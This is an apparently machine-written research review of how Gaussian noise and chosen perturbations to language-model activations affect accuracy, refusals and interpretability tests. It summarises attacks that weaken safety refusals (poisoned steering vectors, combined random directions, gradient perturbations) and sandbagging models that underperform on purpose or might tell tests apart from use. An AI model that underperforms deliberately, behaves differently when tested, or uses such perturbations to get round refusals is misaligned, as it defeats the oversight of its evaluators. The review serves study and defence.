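Random noise is a weak attack for anyone who can compute a network's gradients, because a perturbation of the same length chosen using those gradients does far more damage. Noise suits attackers who can disturb the activations without knowing much about the network, or who only want it to fail. Random disturbances can also make a language model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. This can happen without an attacker, when someone changes the activations for a harmless purpose.

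### Who can reach the activations

Most people who use a commercial language model can only send it text or files. Changing its activations directly requires another kind of access:

| Route | What the attacker needs to control | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Physical faults | The device, or its power supply or clock | A few calculations at a time, often without knowing which ones matter |
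| Tampered model file | The model before its owner installs it | Any layer, on any input |
| Retrieval and multimodal systems | The part that passes documents or images to the model as vectors | The activations at those positions |
| Shared steering vectors | The vectors, or the examples from which users compute them | Usually one layer, at every token |

Miah and Bi (2024) showed in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* that a noise module hidden in a model's architecture can serve as a backdoor.

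*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) describes the third route. Some retrieval systems encode documents as vectors and place them next to the prompt's activations without turning them back into tokens, and some multimodal models do the same with images. Whoever controls this step can insert any activations they like. Someone who can only submit a document or an image has less control, because the system's encoder computes the vectors and may be unable to produce the ones the attacker wants.

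A newer attack uses steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it write in bullet points. Users can download vectors that others have computed, or the example texts needed to compute them. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) shows that a malicious contributor can corrupt those examples so that a vector with an innocent purpose also weakens the model's refusals.

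### Laser faults on a small chip

In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) tested a physical attack. They opened the package of a cheap microcontroller, ran a small network with random weights on it, and fired a laser at the chip while it computed a neuron's activation function. The laser made the chip skip an instruction, so a ReLU neuron output zero whatever its input. A sigmoid neuron output 1 − y instead of y, and a neuron with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, output −y. Faults in the final step, which turns scores into probabilities, produced either no output or invalid values.

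The researchers then simulated many such faults in handwritten-digit classifiers that were about 97–98% accurate. The faults hit random neurons in the last hidden layer, which had 15 to 80 neurons. To make a network misclassify more than half of the inputs, an attacker had to hit at least three quarters of the neurons in a ReLU layer, or at least half in a sigmoid or tanh layer.

A simple calculation suggests why ReLU networks tolerated more faults. Suppose all the neurons contribute about equally and faults affect a share q of them. Setting those neurons to zero leaves, on average, a share 1 − q of what the layer adds to each class score. The scores shrink together, so the highest one often stays highest. Reversing the neurons' signs leaves only 1 − 2q, because each faulty neuron also cancels a working one. At q = 0.5, the average difference between the class scores is zero, so the prediction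 is close to a guess. A sigmoid fault also reverses the sign of the neuron's distance from 0.5, which fits the finding that sigmoid and tanh networks followed the same trend.

An attacker would find these conditions hard to meet. Faulting three quarters of a layer of 80 ReLU neurons takes 60 faults for every input. In the laboratory, the researchers injected only one fault each time the chip computed an activation function, and they tested attacks on many neurons at once only in simulation. They suggest that cheaper methods, such as disturbing the supply voltage, could also cause faults, but these methods are less precise than a laser.

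Breier and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the weights and so hits neurons at random. An attacker who knew which neurons mattered most might need fewer faults. Zeroing a neuron is also a mild fault compared with flipping a high-order bit, which sharply reduced accuracy in Debnath and colleagues' experiments when it affected 10% of values. The three-quarters figure therefore applies only to zeroing random neurons in these small networks, and can't be converted into a noise fraction for Gaussian noise.

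### What a chosen perturbation can do

A laser fault can make a classifier wrong, but the attacker has little say over the wrong answer. Fort studied the opposite case, in which the attacker can set activations freely and compute gradients. The goal was to make a language model continue a text with an exact sequence of tokens. Fort found that the longest sequence an attacker can dictate follows a simple law:

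t_max = κfa ÷ n

- t_max is the number of output tokens at which the attack succeeds half of the time.
- a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls.
- f is the fraction of the elements in those activations that the attacker controls.
- n is the number of targets that one perturbation has to hit at the same time, each with its own prompt and its own continuation. It has nothing to do with the width of the layer, which n stands for elsewhere.
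- κ, the attack multiplier, is a constant measured separately for each model.

Fort measured κ in eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It ranged from 24.2 in Pythia-70M to 128.4 in Pythia-1.4B, so an attacker who controls all the activations of one token in Pythia-1.4B can dictate about 128 output tokens. An attacker who controls only a random quarter of those activations can dictate about 32. If the same perturbation also has to work on four prompts at once, the number falls to about 8 per prompt.

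The attack multiplier depends more on the length of the activation vector than on the number of parameters. Pythia models needed about 15 to 24 activation elements for each dictated token. Pythia-2.8B, the largest model, had a lower multiplier than Pythia-1.4B, so the relationship is only approximate.

In this law, the number of tokens the perturbation can dictate is directly proportional to the fraction f, whereas the earlier results for images depended on the square root of f. The difference arises because Fort set no limit on the perturbation's size. Each dictated token is a separate condition the perturbation must satisfy, and the number of elements limits how many it can satisfy at once.

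Because the attack has no size limit, the law also does not show how small a successful perturbation can be. An attack that needs very large activations might be easy to detect. Fort's detailed experiments used random text and changed the activations right after the embedding layer, in models that are small by current standards. The law is good evidence that control over a few activations can give precise control over the output, but κ may differ in a modern model.

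Random noise can't give an attacker this kind of control. The models had vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so even if noise made every token equally likely, the chance of producing a particular ten-token sequence would be about 1 in 10⁴⁷.

Distance between the perturbed token and the output gives little protection. In Pythia-70M, perturbing the first token worked just as well with 100 unrelated tokens before the output as with none. With 2,000 unrelated tokens, the attacker could still dictate about eight output tokens.

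Limiting users to text helps much more. Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to control one output token in Pythia-70M, but could control 24 output tokens by changing the activations of one input token. Direct access to activations therefore let an attacker control about 200 times as many output tokens per input token.

### When an attacker would still choose random noise

An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients, so they have little reason to use random noise. Because of the √n gap described earlier, a noise vector would usually have to be many times as long as a gradient-based perturbation to have the same effect, and it could not select a particular answer. This applies to most people who can tamper with a model file, since they normally have the whole model.

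Noise makes more sense as an attack for someone who can disturb a chip but can't read the weights or set exact values. It also suits an attacker who only wants to make a system unreliable, because many different errors would do that. In that case, the noise tests described earlier measure the threat directly if the tester's noise resembles what the attacker can produce. A network that keeps its accuracy at the largest σ an attacker can cause is reasonably safe from that attacker.

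An attacker who has no gradients but can try many disturbances and see the results falls between these two cases. By keeping the disturbances that work, the attacker turns random attempts into a chosen perturbation. A test that averages over random draws will underestimate what this attacker can do.

### Random disturbances and refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and several studies have tested whether these refusals survive disturbances to the activations. Shahani and colleagues reported in May 2025 that Gaussian activation noise raised the rate of harmful output by up to 27% in open-weight models, while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. The 27% could mean percentage points or a relative increase. From a baseline of 10%, the first would give a rate of 37% and the second 12.7%. The figure is also the largest increase they found, so a typical increase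 would be smaller.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested steering in random directions by drawing a vector from a Gaussian distribution and adding it to the activations of one layer at every token. On 100 harmful requests, this raised compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. The overall rate was 4.6% for Llama3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures come from the revised paper. The first version gave a range of 2% to 27%, so the exact rates are less certain than the finding that compliance rises above zero.

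The vectors in this experiment were large, between 0.75 and 2 times as long as the average activation vector. Every token also received the same vector, whereas an ordinary test draws independent noise for each token. When attention averages information from 100 tokens equally, independent noise shrinks to a tenth of its size, but a shared vector doesn't shrink. We therefore expect independent noise of the same length to have less effect on the information later tokens receive from earlier ones.

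Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared such disturbances across layers and models in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*. In an earlier version, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), they directly compared Gaussian noise with a perturbation chosen using gradients. They rescaled both to the same mean and spread as the activations, which makes each perturbation exactly as long as the activation vector it disturbs. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that succeeded at each model's most vulnerable layer.

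| Model | Gaussian noise | Chosen with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, safety-trained | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety-trained | 41% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 55% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 69% | 64% |

The chosen perturbation succeeded at most twice as often as noise. This is consistent with the √n gap, which concerns the length needed to cause an error, because the experiment kept the length fixed at a very high level. Noise as long as the activations already succeeds often, and since no success rate can exceed 100%, the chosen perturbation could not do many times better. Measuring the gap would require shrinking the chosen perturbation until it succeeded only as often as noise. At the length used, a gradient computed at the clean activations may also no longer point in a useful direction, which could explain why noise did slightly better on the base version of Llama.

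The safety-trained models almost never complied without noise, but adding it brought their compliance rates much closer to those of the base models, which had no safety training. Noise therefore seems to remove part of the effect of safety training.

Gu and colleagues also report that noise succeeded on 89% of requests to the safety-trained Qwen model in at least one layer. The model has 28 layers, so noise had 28 chances to succeed on each request, and even a low success rate per layer could produce a figure this high. If the attempts were independent and each had an 8% chance of success, noise would succeed at least once on 90% of requests. Reporting the result for the most vulnerable layer also inflates the success rate, though by less, because that layer ranks highest partly by chance.

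The two groups' results for Llama-3.1-8B differ almost tenfold, at 4.6% for random directions and 41% for Gaussian noise. The groups used different requests, judges and ways of applying the disturbance, and only one of the figures comes from the most vulnerable layer, so neither is a general rate at which noise breaks refusals.

### Chosen and harmless directions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts. These directions raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random ones did, even though most of the effective ones represented harmless concepts, such as brand identity.

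Of 1,000 concept directions, 817 made the model comply with at least one of 100 harmful requests. Testing so many requests raises that share, since a direction with only a 2% chance of working on each would work at least once 87% of the time. The most effective direction worked on 35 requests, and success on one kind of request didn't reliably predict success on another. A developer therefore can't reliably find the dangerous directions by testing them on a few requests.

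When the researchers combined random directions that had already made a model comply with one request, compliance with other requests was about four times as high as with a single random direction. In Falcon3-7B it rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, but in Qwen2.5-32B the combined vector did worse than a random one. The method didn't need gradients, so a model that looks fairly safe under random noise may be much less safe against someone who can see which directions work and combine them.

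In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured how steering vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy change the success rate of simple jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Steering raised success rates by as much as 57 points or lowered them by as much as 50. The researchers' explanation for these changes builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusals in 13 open chat models depend on one direction in the residual stream. In five of the six models Li and colleagues tested, a vector's alignment with that direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it explained almost none.

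They also removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, which consistently reduced the vector's effect on safety. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the rest of the vector stayed the same.

In a layer of 4,096 elements, a random vector typically has only 1/64 of its length along the refusal direction. Even a random vector twice as long as the activations would typically move them along that direction by only about 3% of their length. Either some refusals depend on a very small difference along this direction, or large random vectors also break refusals in other ways. The success of combined directions suggests that the useful ones have something in common, but they transfer poorly between requests, so much of the effect is probably specific to each request.

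### Small margins or incoherent answers

One possible explanation for these results is that refusals have small margins. Suppose a model's first word decides whether it refuses, and the refusal word scores 4 points above its closest alternative, while each token in a calculation leads by 10. If noise shifts every lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, the refusal fails about 2.3% of the time, while a given token in the calculation changes less than once in three million times. Noise could then weaken refusals while barely affecting even long calculations, the pattern Shahani and colleagues reported.

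Several findings support this explanation:

- *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering for harmless purposes, such as a particular output format, moved probability away from the words that usually open a refusal. Jailbreaks then succeeded substantially more often.
- Gu and colleagues found that some requests were vulnerable at every layer. A request that the model only narrowly refuses should behave in this way, because its margin is small wherever one disturbs the network.
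- Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models on 876 harmful prompts without adding any activation noise. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts produced both refusals and compliance when only the random seed or the sampling temperature changed. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words.

However, Larsen's result could occur without many borderline prompts. If each prompt had just a 1% chance of compliance in each of the 20 combinations of seed and temperature, 18% of prompts would show both refusal and compliance. The result could therefore reflect a few very unstable refusals or a slight instability in all of them.

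A model's opening words may not determine whether it gives a harmful answer. Korznikov and colleagues saw a steered model begin with a safety disclaimer and then give the harmful answer. A full account would have to include the margins at later points in the answer, because noise can still change its course there. Gu and colleagues found that the effects of disturbances built up as a model generated more tokens.

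Another possible explanation for weakened refusals is that noise makes models incoherent, so they lose the ability to refuse along with their other abilities. How much this affects the reported failure rate depends on how meaningless answers are scored. Suppose a model refuses 100 harmful requests without noise, but with noise it refuses only 65, gives meaningless answers to 30 and gives coherent harmful answers to 5. The failure rate is 35% if every answer other than a refusal counts as a failure, but 5% if meaningless answers count as safe.

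Korznikov and colleagues used the stricter rule and still found harmful compliance, so incoherence cannot explain all of it. In their tests, compliance rose with the strength of the disturbance up to a point, then fell as the answers lost coherence. Shahani and colleagues found that reasoning survived, which also counts against incoherence as the explanation if it holds for the same models and noise levels at which harmful output rose. Incoherence is still a problem at high noise levels, since Gu and colleagues saw output break down in some tests when they did not rescale their perturbations.

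Small margins therefore explain more of the evidence, but the evidence does not yet show that refusals are more fragile than other decisions. If a model refuses every harmful request without noise, noise can only increase compliance. A fair comparison would also count how often noise makes the model refuse harmless requests. If refusals and helpful answers with equal margins failed equally often, noise would have no special effect on safety.

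Such a test would need to score each answer as a refusal, a coherent answer or an incoherent one. Li and colleagues already use a separate category for incomprehensible answers to harmful requests. Also recording each request's margin before noise is added would show directly whether the refusals with the smallest margins fail first.

Developers can train models to resist these disturbances. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned models while perturbing their most fragile layers, which made refusals more robust without reducing general performance. But they also found that a different layer can become the most vulnerable after this training, so a developer who retests only the original one could miss the new weakness.

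## What noise tests measure in language models

Accuracy loss measures sensitivity only if the noisy model still works in roughly the same way as the clean one, which is often not true of language models. Noise can push the activations into states that never occur in normal use, where later layers no longer work as usual. Many models can also detect the noise, and noise sometimes raises a model's score. Results depend heavily on σ, and a value that has no visible effect on one model can leave another unable to answer simple questions.

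### How much noise each model tolerates

Fornasiere and colleagues measured the usable range of σ in eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They put two sentences into a prompt and added Gaussian noise to the output of every attention and feed-forward block at the tokens of one sentence. In one experiment, they asked the model to identify the sentence with added noise. In another, they asked an easy comprehension question, such as which sentence was about animals. They also ran both experiments with dropout instead of noise.

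The lower end of each model's range is the largest σ at which the model still did no better than guessing in the first experiment. The upper end is the largest σ before its score on the comprehension questions fell below 95% in the second.

| Model | Lower end of σ range | Upper end of σ range | Highest tolerated dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.46 |
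| Gemma4-31B | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

No single σ suits all eight models. At σ = 0.05, the noise would exceed the range of the first four, fall inside Olmo's, and be too weak to show up in the last three. A tester who compared accuracy loss at that value would conclude that four models are fragile and four are robust.

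The highest tolerated σ varies nearly 70-fold between models, and the dropout results suggest that most of this variation comes from the scale of the activations. Dropout adjusts to scale automatically because it removes a fraction of the activations. By the formula given earlier, dropout at rate q changes a vector by √(q/(1 − q)) times its own length, so the tolerated rates correspond to changes between 0.9 and 2.5 times the length of the block's output, which is less than a threefold difference. The order of the models also changes. Gemma has the third-lowest limit for noise but the second-highest for dropout. Dropout and noise are different disturbances, so their limits need not agree exactly, but a tester has to scale σ to each model, by one of the methods described earlier, before comparing models.

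The upper limit also applies only to very easy questions. Harder questions probably have smaller margins, so accuracy on them can fall a lot at noise levels that the easy questions tolerate. The limit would probably be lower if the noise covered the whole prompt instead of one sentence.

### Models can detect the noise

When the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models picked out the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most did so every time. Most models reached 90% accuracy even when the sentence had only three tokens. Disturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than disturbing all of them.

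Fornasiere and colleagues tested several simple explanations:

- Noise might draw a model towards the disturbed sentence whatever the question. In the comprehension test, the disturbed sentence was the right answer in only half of the trials, so such a model would have scored about 50%. Within the tolerated range, the models scored at least 95%.
- The disturbed sentence might simply look improbable to the model. But when the disturbed sentence came second, most models gave it a higher probability than they gave the same sentence without the disturbance.
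- The prompt might have told the models what to look for. They could still find the disturbed sentence after the researchers removed the announcement that a disturbance was coming.

The researchers also asked each model whether a single sentence was disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the top of the tolerated range, most models answered "yes" to at least 95.9% of noisy sentences and at least 66% of those with dropout. They rarely answered "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", so noise did not make them say "yes" to everything. Llama, Gemma and Olmo did worse on this test. Olmo could locate a disturbed sentence but seldom reported a disturbance when it saw only one sentence. Its later training had made it more likely to answer "no" to any question without a clear answer.

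Telling noise from dropout was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate for both disturbances as the strength increased. Given the labels "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B correctly chose "jitter" for up to 86.7% of noisy sentences. None of 50 pairs of control labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. Given a few labelled examples in the prompt, most of the other models learned to tell noise from dropout.

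These abilities are surprising because, according to the models' technical documentation, none of the models was trained with either disturbance. Olmo developed the ability to locate a disturbance late in pretraining, well after it could answer the comprehension questions. Later training stages raised its accuracy at locating disturbances above 95%.

The experiments show that information about the noise is available to the models at values of σ a tester might well choose. In every model, the lower end of the range is about a quarter to a half of the upper end, so noise can become detectable well before it harms comprehension. The experiments asked the models about the noise directly, so they do not show that a model behaves differently on an ordinary task when it detects noise.

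A model's ability to detect noise matters most in tests of behaviour, such as whether it follows its safety rules. Fornasiere and colleagues raise a related concern about dropout, which developers sometimes use in training but switch off afterwards. A model that recognised dropout could tell when its answers might lead to changes in its weights, then give the expected answer during training and a different one in use. A model that associated Gaussian noise with testing could likewise give the expected answer in a noise test and a different one in use. For ordinary accuracy tests, a more immediate problem is that the noisy activations may be unlike anything the later layers were trained to process.

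### Noise that puts a model off distribution

The best evidence on this problem comes from activation patching, a method for finding which parts of a model produce a particular answer. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on a corrupted version of the prompt, so that it no longer gives that answer.
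3. Repeat the corrupted run, but restore the activations of one component to their clean values.

If the model answers "Paris" again in the third run, the restored component carries information that the answer depends on. The researcher repeats the third run for each component in turn.

One way to corrupt the prompt is to add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower". Another is to replace those words with something similar, such as "The Colosseum", which removes the same information but leaves the model with an ordinary sentence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods, using noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

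Noise and word replacement gave different results for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. With noise, the effect of restoring feed-forward blocks peaked clearly around layer 16, but this peak almost disappeared with word replacement. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers were restored at once. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement produced the sharper peak.

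In a second task, the model should complete the sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads in GPT-2 small that produce this answer. Attention heads are the parts of an attention block that each determine which tokens to draw information from. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and found that noise and replacement identified different subsets of those heads. Under noise, one head that normally helps detect the repeated name seemed to make the answer worse.

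The heads that copy the final name normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Replacement preserved this pattern, with the two names swapped. Under noise, the heads gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. By itself, this near-even split is weak evidence of a malfunction, because it would also be expected if the model had only lost the information about which name appeared twice.

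In a further, more convincing test, Zhang and Nanda restored the output of the earlier heads that control which name the copying heads avoid. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, this brought the model's preference for the correct name back to 1.04 after replacement but only 0.49 after noise, so the noise must have disrupted something else as well.

A language model may lose accuracy in a noise test because the noise hides information that the answer depends on, or because it stops later components from using information that is still there. A large loss when noise is added at one layer therefore does not show that the layer holds something important.

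In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers had planted a trigger, a three-word Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. To trace how the trigger works, they corrupted the phrase with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation matched that of the embeddings. The model's output contained degenerate text, such as repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags, in 6 of 10 test cases.

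They then repeated their main measurements with a milder corruption, replacing the phrase with common English words such as "the" and "of". The table shows how much of the switch to French returned when they restored the activations at the last token of the prompt.

| Where they restored the activations | After noise | After common words |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 1% | 47% |
| Layers 7, 15 and 31 | Within about 3 points of common words | Within about 3 points of noise |

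The large difference at layer 3 may arise because the heads that combine the Latin words into a single signal are in layers 3 to 7 and still need to read the other trigger tokens. Noise leaves nothing coherent at those positions, while common words leave enough for the restored signal to survive. By layer 7 the signal has already formed, so the choice of corruption makes little difference.

The main conclusions held under both corruptions. The signal forms in the early layers, passes through a single token position, and becomes French output mainly in the last feed-forward block. This supports using noise to find large effects, but not treating its percentages as exact, particularly in early layers. Findings about smaller effects are less certain. The heads in GPT-2 small on which noise and replacement disagreed each contributed less than Gaperon's last block, which accounted for about 62%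 of the trigger's effect.

Both studies used noise strong enough to destroy the information in a token. Weaker noise that a model tolerates may do less damage to the later layers. The comprehension test alone cannot confirm this, because a model can pick the right letter in a two-way choice and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph.

### When noise raises a model's score

Noise can also improve a model's accuracy, which gives a negative accuracy loss. The best-known case involves sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2025, first released in 2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of sandbagging models rather than their activations. Some random draws of the noise improved these models' performance, while ordinary models tended to get worse.

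A likely explanation is that noise disrupts the tendency to underperform more than the ability to do the task. This would resemble the small-margin explanation for weakened refusals. If so, whether accuracy rises or falls depends on which behaviour is more fragile, and a small accuracy loss could be the net result of two large effects that mostly cancel.

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* independently reproduced the main effect with a different model and dataset. In some cases, a little noise lowered the score before more noise raised it, so a tester who tried only one small σ would have missed the improvement.

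Later results were weaker. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested a similar kind of weight noise on two versions of Llama-3.3-70B that researchers had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. For each task, they divided the best accuracy across all noise levels and random seeds by the average accuracy without noise:

| Situation | Best noisy score ÷ clean score |
|---|---|
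| Prompt tells the model to underperform | about 2 |
| Model trained to underperform on the task | 1.094 |
| Model performing normally on the task | 1.038 |

The difference between the last two rows was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the results varied too much between tasks to identify an underperforming model reliably. The improvement also correlated strongly (r = 0.74) with how far the model's score fell below the original Llama's. This relationship was much the same with and without the password, so noise seemed to reveal underperformance whether or not it was deliberate.

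The ratio is also biased upwards because it uses the best of many noisy runs. Suppose noise leaves average accuracy at 50% but makes individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 20 runs would then score about 55.6% on average, a ratio of 1.11, even though the noise uncovered no hidden ability. With the same variation around a clean score of 25%, the ratio would be 1.22. Deliberate underperformance lowers the clean score, so this effect could explain part of the correlation and part of the difference between the last two rows.

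Weight noise can also improve models that are not hiding anything. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 to the weights of ordinary Qwen2.5 models. Some noisy copies did better than the original on tasks such as mathematics problems, and the share that did so grew with model size. A copy that improved on one task often got worse on others. Some of the gains came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

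The follow-up study *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) drew 300 random weight changes for each of 18 models, kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of problems, and tested those 20 on new problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, some of the selected changes still helped in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth did. Most of the selected changes had therefore scored well the first time at least partly by luck.

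*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) describes a simpler method that leaves the weights unchanged. It adds a random number to each logit and keeps those numbers fixed while the model writes its answer. Choosing the best of many sets of these numbers recovered the gains from weight noise. The numbers are a constant offset to the model's last activations, so a test that reuses one noise vector for every input could produce the same kind of improvement. Averaging over fresh draws avoids this, as does choosing the best draw on one set of questions and testing it on another.

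Evidence that activation noise can uncover hidden abilities is weaker than the evidence for weight noise. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies three kinds of model that keep a secret from an auditor trying to discover it. The researchers added noise to the activations of one layer, choosing the best layer and noise level for each model from the many they tried. Answers from the noisy models did not significantly improve the auditor's success rate. Keeping a secret differs from underperforming on a test, so this result does not contradict Tice and colleagues. Weight noise is not reliable in every setting either. *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, which covers noise in both weights and activations, describes noise as "surprisingly ineffective" in one experiment with a password-locked model.

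A higher score under noise is a reason to investigate a model further, for example by training it briefly on the task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on a single worked example fully restored the underperforming models' performance on that task. Some ordinary models also improved, so improvement after training does not prove that a model was underperforming deliberately.

### Controls for a language model test

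A tester can check for most of these problems with a few extra measurements. The first is the range of noise the model tolerates, measured with noise at the same layers and tokens as in the main test, because the limits found by Fornasiere and colleagues apply only to noise on one sentence. The tester then runs the main test at several values of σ within that range, such as 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.010 for Llama3.1-8B in Fornasiere and colleagues' set-up. If accuracy changes abruptly between two values, the tester needs to try values between them before drawing any conclusion about sensitivity.

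The next step is to run a neutral task, which uses the same text and noise but does not depend on the ability under test. Suppose accuracy on a reasoning task falls from 80% to 65%. If accuracy on the neutral task falls from 80% to 66%, the noise has probably harmed the model in general. If it falls only to 78%, reasoning is more sensitive to the noise. The two tasks should have similar margins without noise, because noise would barely lower accuracy on an easy neutral task, which would make every other ability look fragile. The easy comprehension questions are therefore a poor neutral task, though they are useful for setting the range.

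Fluency needs its own check, especially if the main test is multiple choice. The tester can let the noisy model write freely, then use the clean model to calculate the perplexity of the text. High perplexity is a sign of incoherence, but endless repetition has low perplexity because it is easy to predict, so the tester should also count repeated phrases and read a sample of the answers. Reporting incoherent or repetitive answers separately from coherent but wrong ones shows how much of the accuracy loss each group accounts for.

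A dropout condition of matching size shows whether the result is specific to Gaussian noise. If the noise is r times as long as the activations it disturbs, the dropout rate that produces a change of the same typical length is

q = r² ÷ (1 + r²)

The matching dropout rate q is 0.1 for noise a third as long as the activations and 0.2 for noise half as long. Similar losses under noise and dropout suggest that the size of the disturbance matters more than its form. If noise does much more damage, one possible reason is that it changes elements normally close to zero, which dropout hardly affects.

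Both conditions could still put the model off distribution in the same way. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words wherever a suitable substitute exists, and the tester can also compare noise with word replacement at the same positions. If noise lowers accuracy on questions about other parts of the text but replacement does not, the loss comes from disruption to the model rather than from missing information.
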